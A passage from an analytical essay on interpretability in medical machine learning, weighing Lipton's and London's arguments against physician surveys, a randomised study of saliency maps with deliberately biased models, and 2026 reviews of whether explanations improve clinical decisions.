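Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists expected a model to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious regions that they would examine themselves. One remarked that for this purpose "it doesn't have to be very accurate". Doctors who think of a model this way may care more about understanding why it picked out a region, and they may ignore a black box however good it is. Hatherley and colleagues argue that this gives designers a reason to build interpretable models even if the doctors' preference is a prejudice, because a model can't help anyone if doctors won't use it.

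Hatherley and colleagues also think that the preference for interpretable models may be justified. A more accurate diagnosis improves a patient's health only if somebody acts on it properly, and they found little evidence that even the most accurate medical models had benefited patients. Part of the reason is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even though they would do better to follow it. Experts are especially prone to it, as are people who have seen the program make even a small mistake, and it is more common when the program seems opaque. Hatherley and colleagues therefore say that a preference for accurate black boxes may also be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for the preference for interpretable models. They don't want to ban black boxes, and they expect that the benefits may eventually justify the risks.

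Some invented figures show how accuracy and use trade off. Suppose that doctors alone catch 70 of every 100 cancers, a black box catches 90 and a readable model catches 85. If doctors follow a model in a fraction f of cases and rely on their own judgment in the rest, then:

cancers caught = 70 + f × (model's catches − 70)

If doctors follow the black box 60% of the time, they catch 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 82. The readable model adds at most 15. Although it is less accurate, it is the better choice if doctors follow it more than 80% of the time. But if they follow the black box more than 75% of the time, they catch more than 85, which is more than they would catch by always following the readable model.

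The formula ignores false alarms, and it assumes that the cases in which doctors follow the model are a random selection. Doctors choose when to follow it, and this could matter more than how often they do. If they could always tell when the readable model had missed a cancer, and could find 70% of those cancers themselves, they would catch about 95 of the 100, more than the black box catches even if doctors always follow it. If they tended to overrule the model when it was right, they would do worse than the formula predicts.

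A hospital could also try to get doctors to follow the black box more often, for instance by showing them good trial results, as London would presumably recommend. Doctors are also not the only stakeholders. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of two citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. Doctors decide which models get used, so a company has a reason to please them, but that doesn't make them right if patients disagree.

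Lipton could accept all of this. He denied that "the doctor just won't accept that" is a solid foundation for a field of study, which needs a stronger justification than a product does. A company that wants doctors to follow its model 80% of the time can use anything that works. It might design a better screen, get a respected colleague to endorse the model, or add a saliency map that has little to do with how the model reaches its predictions. If the doctors' prejudice faded, the company could drop the map. A research field that measured success this way would reward explanations for being persuasive. Lipton had warned in *Mythos* that designing explanations to placate users may produce, deliberately or not, ones that are plausible but misleading.

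The other argument, that interpretable models may lead to better care, is a more promising foundation. Researchers can measure whether doctors catch more cancers with a readable model than with a black box, and they might find that doctors don't. This test would give researchers an agreed way to tell success from failure, as the engineers have in Lipton's fruit example. They could run it whether or not any doctor had refused to accept a prediction.

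## What doctors ask for, and what explanations do for them

Lipton complained in 2017 that few researchers had asked stakeholders what they want. At least one survey of doctors had been published 36 years earlier. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) questioned 146 physicians about consultation systems, computer programs that advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 to +2. They gave their highest average rating, 1.42, to a system's ability to explain its decisions to them. Being portable and available at any time averaged 1.14, making tests and treatments more cost-efficient averaged 0.85, and never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45.

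Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was very accurate. This is close to the speech Lipton invented, but their survey doesn't establish it. The physicians rated a list of features and didn't have to accept or refuse an actual diagnosis. The score of −0.45 shows that they would tolerate some mistakes, as they must with colleagues, but Teach and Shortliffe didn't ask them to choose between accuracy and explanations. The group was also unusual, since 85 of the physicians had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford and the other 61 had ties to its medical school.

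The survey still counts, at least partly, against Lipton's charge that few had asked what "precisely" doctors want, though it shows little about what kind of explanation they had in mind. A doctor in 1981 could expect a program to list the rules it had applied, because experts had usually written those rules by hand, but a neural network has no such list. The survey does suggest that the wish for explanations came not only from unfamiliarity with these systems. Half of the people who took the course about them filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, with the requirements in the same order of importance.

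### Asking doctors about machine learning

Within machine learning, Lipton was closer to the truth. A year later, in *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) complained that researchers assumed that linear models and decision trees make sense to people. They trained a neural network to predict which heart failure patients would die within a year, then showed 14 doctors different kinds of information about it. These included the data, the training method, the network's accuracy, and decision trees and linear models that approximated the network within each band of risk.

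The doctors rated the linear approximations least useful. Thirty computer scientists, asked to predict an average doctor's reaction, had expected doctors to rate the approximations about as highly as the trees. They also thought doctors would care little about the training method, but doctors found it nearly as useful as details of the data. In another part of the study, doctors could change a patient's details and watch the predicted risk change. This raised their confidence a lot, while finding out whether the patient had survived raised it only a little, the reverse of what the computer scientists had predicted.

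Lahav and colleagues acknowledge that they needed more participants to get statistically significant results. Their study also looked for whatever would raise doctors' confidence in the network, but a doctor can become more confident in a model without becoming better at judging it. *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018) has the same weakness. Five doctors scored explanations for 30 diagnoses of hip fracture, which they had to imagine came from an untrusted source. They preferred computer-generated sentences to saliency maps, and liked the two together best. But a sentence that reads like a colleague's report might satisfy a doctor whether or not it reflects what the network did.

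Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, asked more open questions. They interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, and believed they were the first to ask clinicians specifically what explanations they need from machine learning. They asked the intensive care staff to imagine an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that the staff had not suspected.

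The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which measurements had set off the alarm, how certain the model was, and whether the prediction fitted established medical evidence. They thought seeing similar past cases could help with a diagnosis, but that nobody in intensive care or an emergency department would have time for it. Lipton was asking for definite answers like these, which vary by department and task.

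Little of this sounds like "the doctor just won't accept that". One junior clinician said of an unexplained prediction, "you have just a number, you can still use it", but would give it less weight. A senior colleague assumed that if something is on a computer, "somebody had already figured it out". The clinicians expected any model to make mistakes and would accept this if they knew where it was weak. Whether they kept using it would depend on how well it matched what they saw in their own patients. But Tonekaboni and colleagues had chosen people who already knew about such tools, so other doctors might be warier.

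### How doctors use AI in 2026

A much larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), shows that doctors now accept AI for many purposes. It covered 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. Among those who answered the question about use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Most of this use was for reading and paperwork, with 39% using AI to summarise research and standards of care and 30% using it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

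Lipton's invented speech could still be accurate despite the 72%. A doctor who has a program draft a progress note knows what happened at the appointment and can correct the draft, but a doctor who gets an unexpected cancer diagnosis from a network may have no quick way to tell if it is right. The 17% doesn't confirm the speech either, since doctors may not use diagnostic AI because their hospital hasn't bought any, or because they are psychiatrists with little use for it.

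The association also asked physicians how important 21 attributes would be in getting them to adopt AI tools. Of those surveyed, 88% said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and efficacy, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. The published results name only some of the attributes, and explanation isn't among them, so we can't tell whether physicians rated it lower or weren't asked about it. Majorities rated all but two of the attributes important, so we can learn little from the ratings about what doctors would refuse to do without.

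The association also asked 422 physicians what evidence they look for when deciding whether to use a tool, and let them pick only two answers. Half picked peer-reviewed research and 40% picked US clinical trials of efficacy. These doctors sound more like London, who wants hospitals to test models as they test drugs, than like the doctor in the speech.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Doctors may want explanations and still make no better decisions with them. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients whose lungs were failing. For each case, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They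 were right 73% of the time on the two cases they did unaided.

They then assessed six cases with predictions from a model. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw saliency maps. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. That model's saliency maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which lie outside the lungs and are unrelated to pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who thought about the map had a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong.

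With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without saliency maps and by 4.4 points with them. With the biased models, it fell by 11.3 points without maps and by 9.1 points with them. The maps' effect on this loss was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with anything from some harm to a benefit of about 7 points, so the study doesn't prove that the maps were useless.

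Later evidence appears more favourable. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured them.

Some of these studies compared doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither, so the prediction alone could account for the improvement. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans first unaided, then with a model's predictions, and then with saliency maps as well. The table shows its results beside the Michigan results, which I converted from gains and losses into accuracy.

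| Clinicians and model | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Only the last two columns separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Accuracy was about one or two points higher with the maps in every row, while the predictions shifted it by 3 to 11 points. The neurosurgeons' gain in the last step was not statistically significant, and it might have come from looking at the same scans a third time.

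Ud Din and colleagues are cautious about their totals. They rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because very few clinicians took part. Results for saliency maps tend to be less encouraging in the better studies. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and maps during their real work and didn't change their diagnoses. In another, on breast cancer, 28 clinicians were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest display.

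Other kinds of explanation look more promising. In one study, 16 readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians made better diagnoses when they saw evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suspect that these methods work because doctors have to compare possibilities instead of only looking at a highlighted area. If so, the benefit may have little to do with understanding the model. But these studies are also small, and there are far fewer of them.

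Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect (including the Michigan study) and two found a decline.

They also give a reason not to treat more trust as a benefit in itself. In two studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the model's advice was wrong, as a hospital would want, but in three others they made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure whether doctors trust a model when they should. By that standard, the 24 studies that found more trust can't be counted as successes until we know how often that trust was warranted.

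### Explanations for one patient or for the whole model

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general but not help them decide about a particular patient. Too often, they said, the user can't judge whether a single explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. The Michigan results fit this argument well, as does the pneumonia case, where researchers discovered the asthma error while comparing models, not deciding how to treat a patient.

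Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, and when a map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the network has recognised the kidney or is reacting to something else in the same place. In health records, each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's weight and glucose, a doctor may be able to judge whether that makes sense, or notice that the model gave little importance to a lab result that worries her.

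This is a good distinction, and it matches what the Toronto clinicians asked for. But it's an argument about what doctors could do. Most experiments so far have used images, so there is less evidence about what doctors would do with records. An input can also look sensible and still mislead, as a plausible weight in a linear model can.

Cinà and colleagues also answer six other criticisms. They respond to the complaint that people misread explanations by arguing that researchers misuse p-values too, and nobody concludes that statistics should give up significance testing. London holds that trials matter more than explanations. Cinà and colleagues respond that hospitals can have both, and that developers could use explanations to reject an implausible model before testing it on patients. I think this is their strongest point, because it doesn't depend on a busy doctor spotting the model's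 error.

### Lipton's later position

Lipton warned in 2016 about explanations built to placate people, and by 2019 he was blunter. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* quotes him that year as saying that the discussion of interpretability "has gone completely off the rails". He describes people looking through "pretty pictures" for the one that shows what they hoped to see, and "throwing spaghetti at the wall and calling it explanations".

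Others in the article disagree with him and with each other. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who works on breast cancer, calls the black box problem "a myth". She says researchers have plenty of ways to interpret a model, and doctors won't worry about interpretability once there is clear evidence that a system works. Anna Goldenberg, one of the researchers behind the Toronto interviews, says doctors are suspicious until they see which clinical factors a system uses. She says they then try it on some cases and decide whether to trust it.

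In *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, a written statement for a US Senate forum, Lipton (2023) objected to proposals that would make explanation methods compulsory. Supporters claimed that these methods could reveal bias and help people anticipate failures, but Lipton wrote that "the literature does not substantiate these claims". He added that the methods generally contradict one another and had failed most tests with human users. He wanted policymakers to require good outcomes and leave the choice of technique open.

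The 2026 reviews mostly support Lipton's criticism of saliency maps and similar methods, which are the ones he named. Eight of the 13 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found no improvement in performance. The 23 favourable studies of decisions in medical imaging seem to contradict him, but Ud Din and colleagues say that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that any form of explanation makes AI safer. A company could presumably satisfy a general mandate for explanations with saliency maps, the cheapest and most familiar option. Lipton's criticism is less informative about explanations that present similar cases or opposing evidence, which he didn't discuss.

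The weaker part of Lipton's statement compares a doctor who consults a diagnostic chatbot to one who searches Google. He says we allow the search because we trust doctors to judge how reliable a source is. A month later, the Michigan study showed hundreds of clinicians doing this badly. A web search at least gives a doctor several sources to compare, while a model's prediction is a single number. If doctors can't reliably spot a bad model, with or without an explanation, somebody has to catch it earlier, so Cinà and colleagues' argument about developers has some force against Lipton.

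### Notes that doctors can check

Lipton also had a commercial interest. When he wrote to the senators, he was chief scientific officer of Abridge, a company that sells AI to health care providers, and rules about explanation could have raised its costs. He disclosed the job and said he was writing in a personal capacity. He had been making the same criticism since 2016, so the job can't have prompted it.

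Abridge's product turns a recording of a doctor's conversation with a patient into a first draft of the clinical note. The draft links back to the conversation, so a doctor who doubts a sentence can check what was said. If the draft says that a patient has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets, the doctor can find out from the recording in a few seconds whether she said so. He doesn't need to know which of the model's parameters produced the sentence.

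Linking the note to the recording does well on Lipton's four questions. The doctor won't accept a note that might contain something false, and he wants a quick way to check it. That is plainly reasonable, and it is feasible because the recording exists. The link lets him verify the note, but it doesn't explain why the model chose those words or when it is likely to go wrong again.

It also doesn't help the doctor find omissions. If the patient mentioned chest pain and the draft leaves it out, there is no sentence to click on, so the doctor has to remember it or go through the whole conversation. And the approach is hard to apply to the cancer diagnosis in Lipton's speech. A link could take the doctor to the right part of the scan, but she would still have to decide whether what she sees there is cancer, which may require a biopsy.
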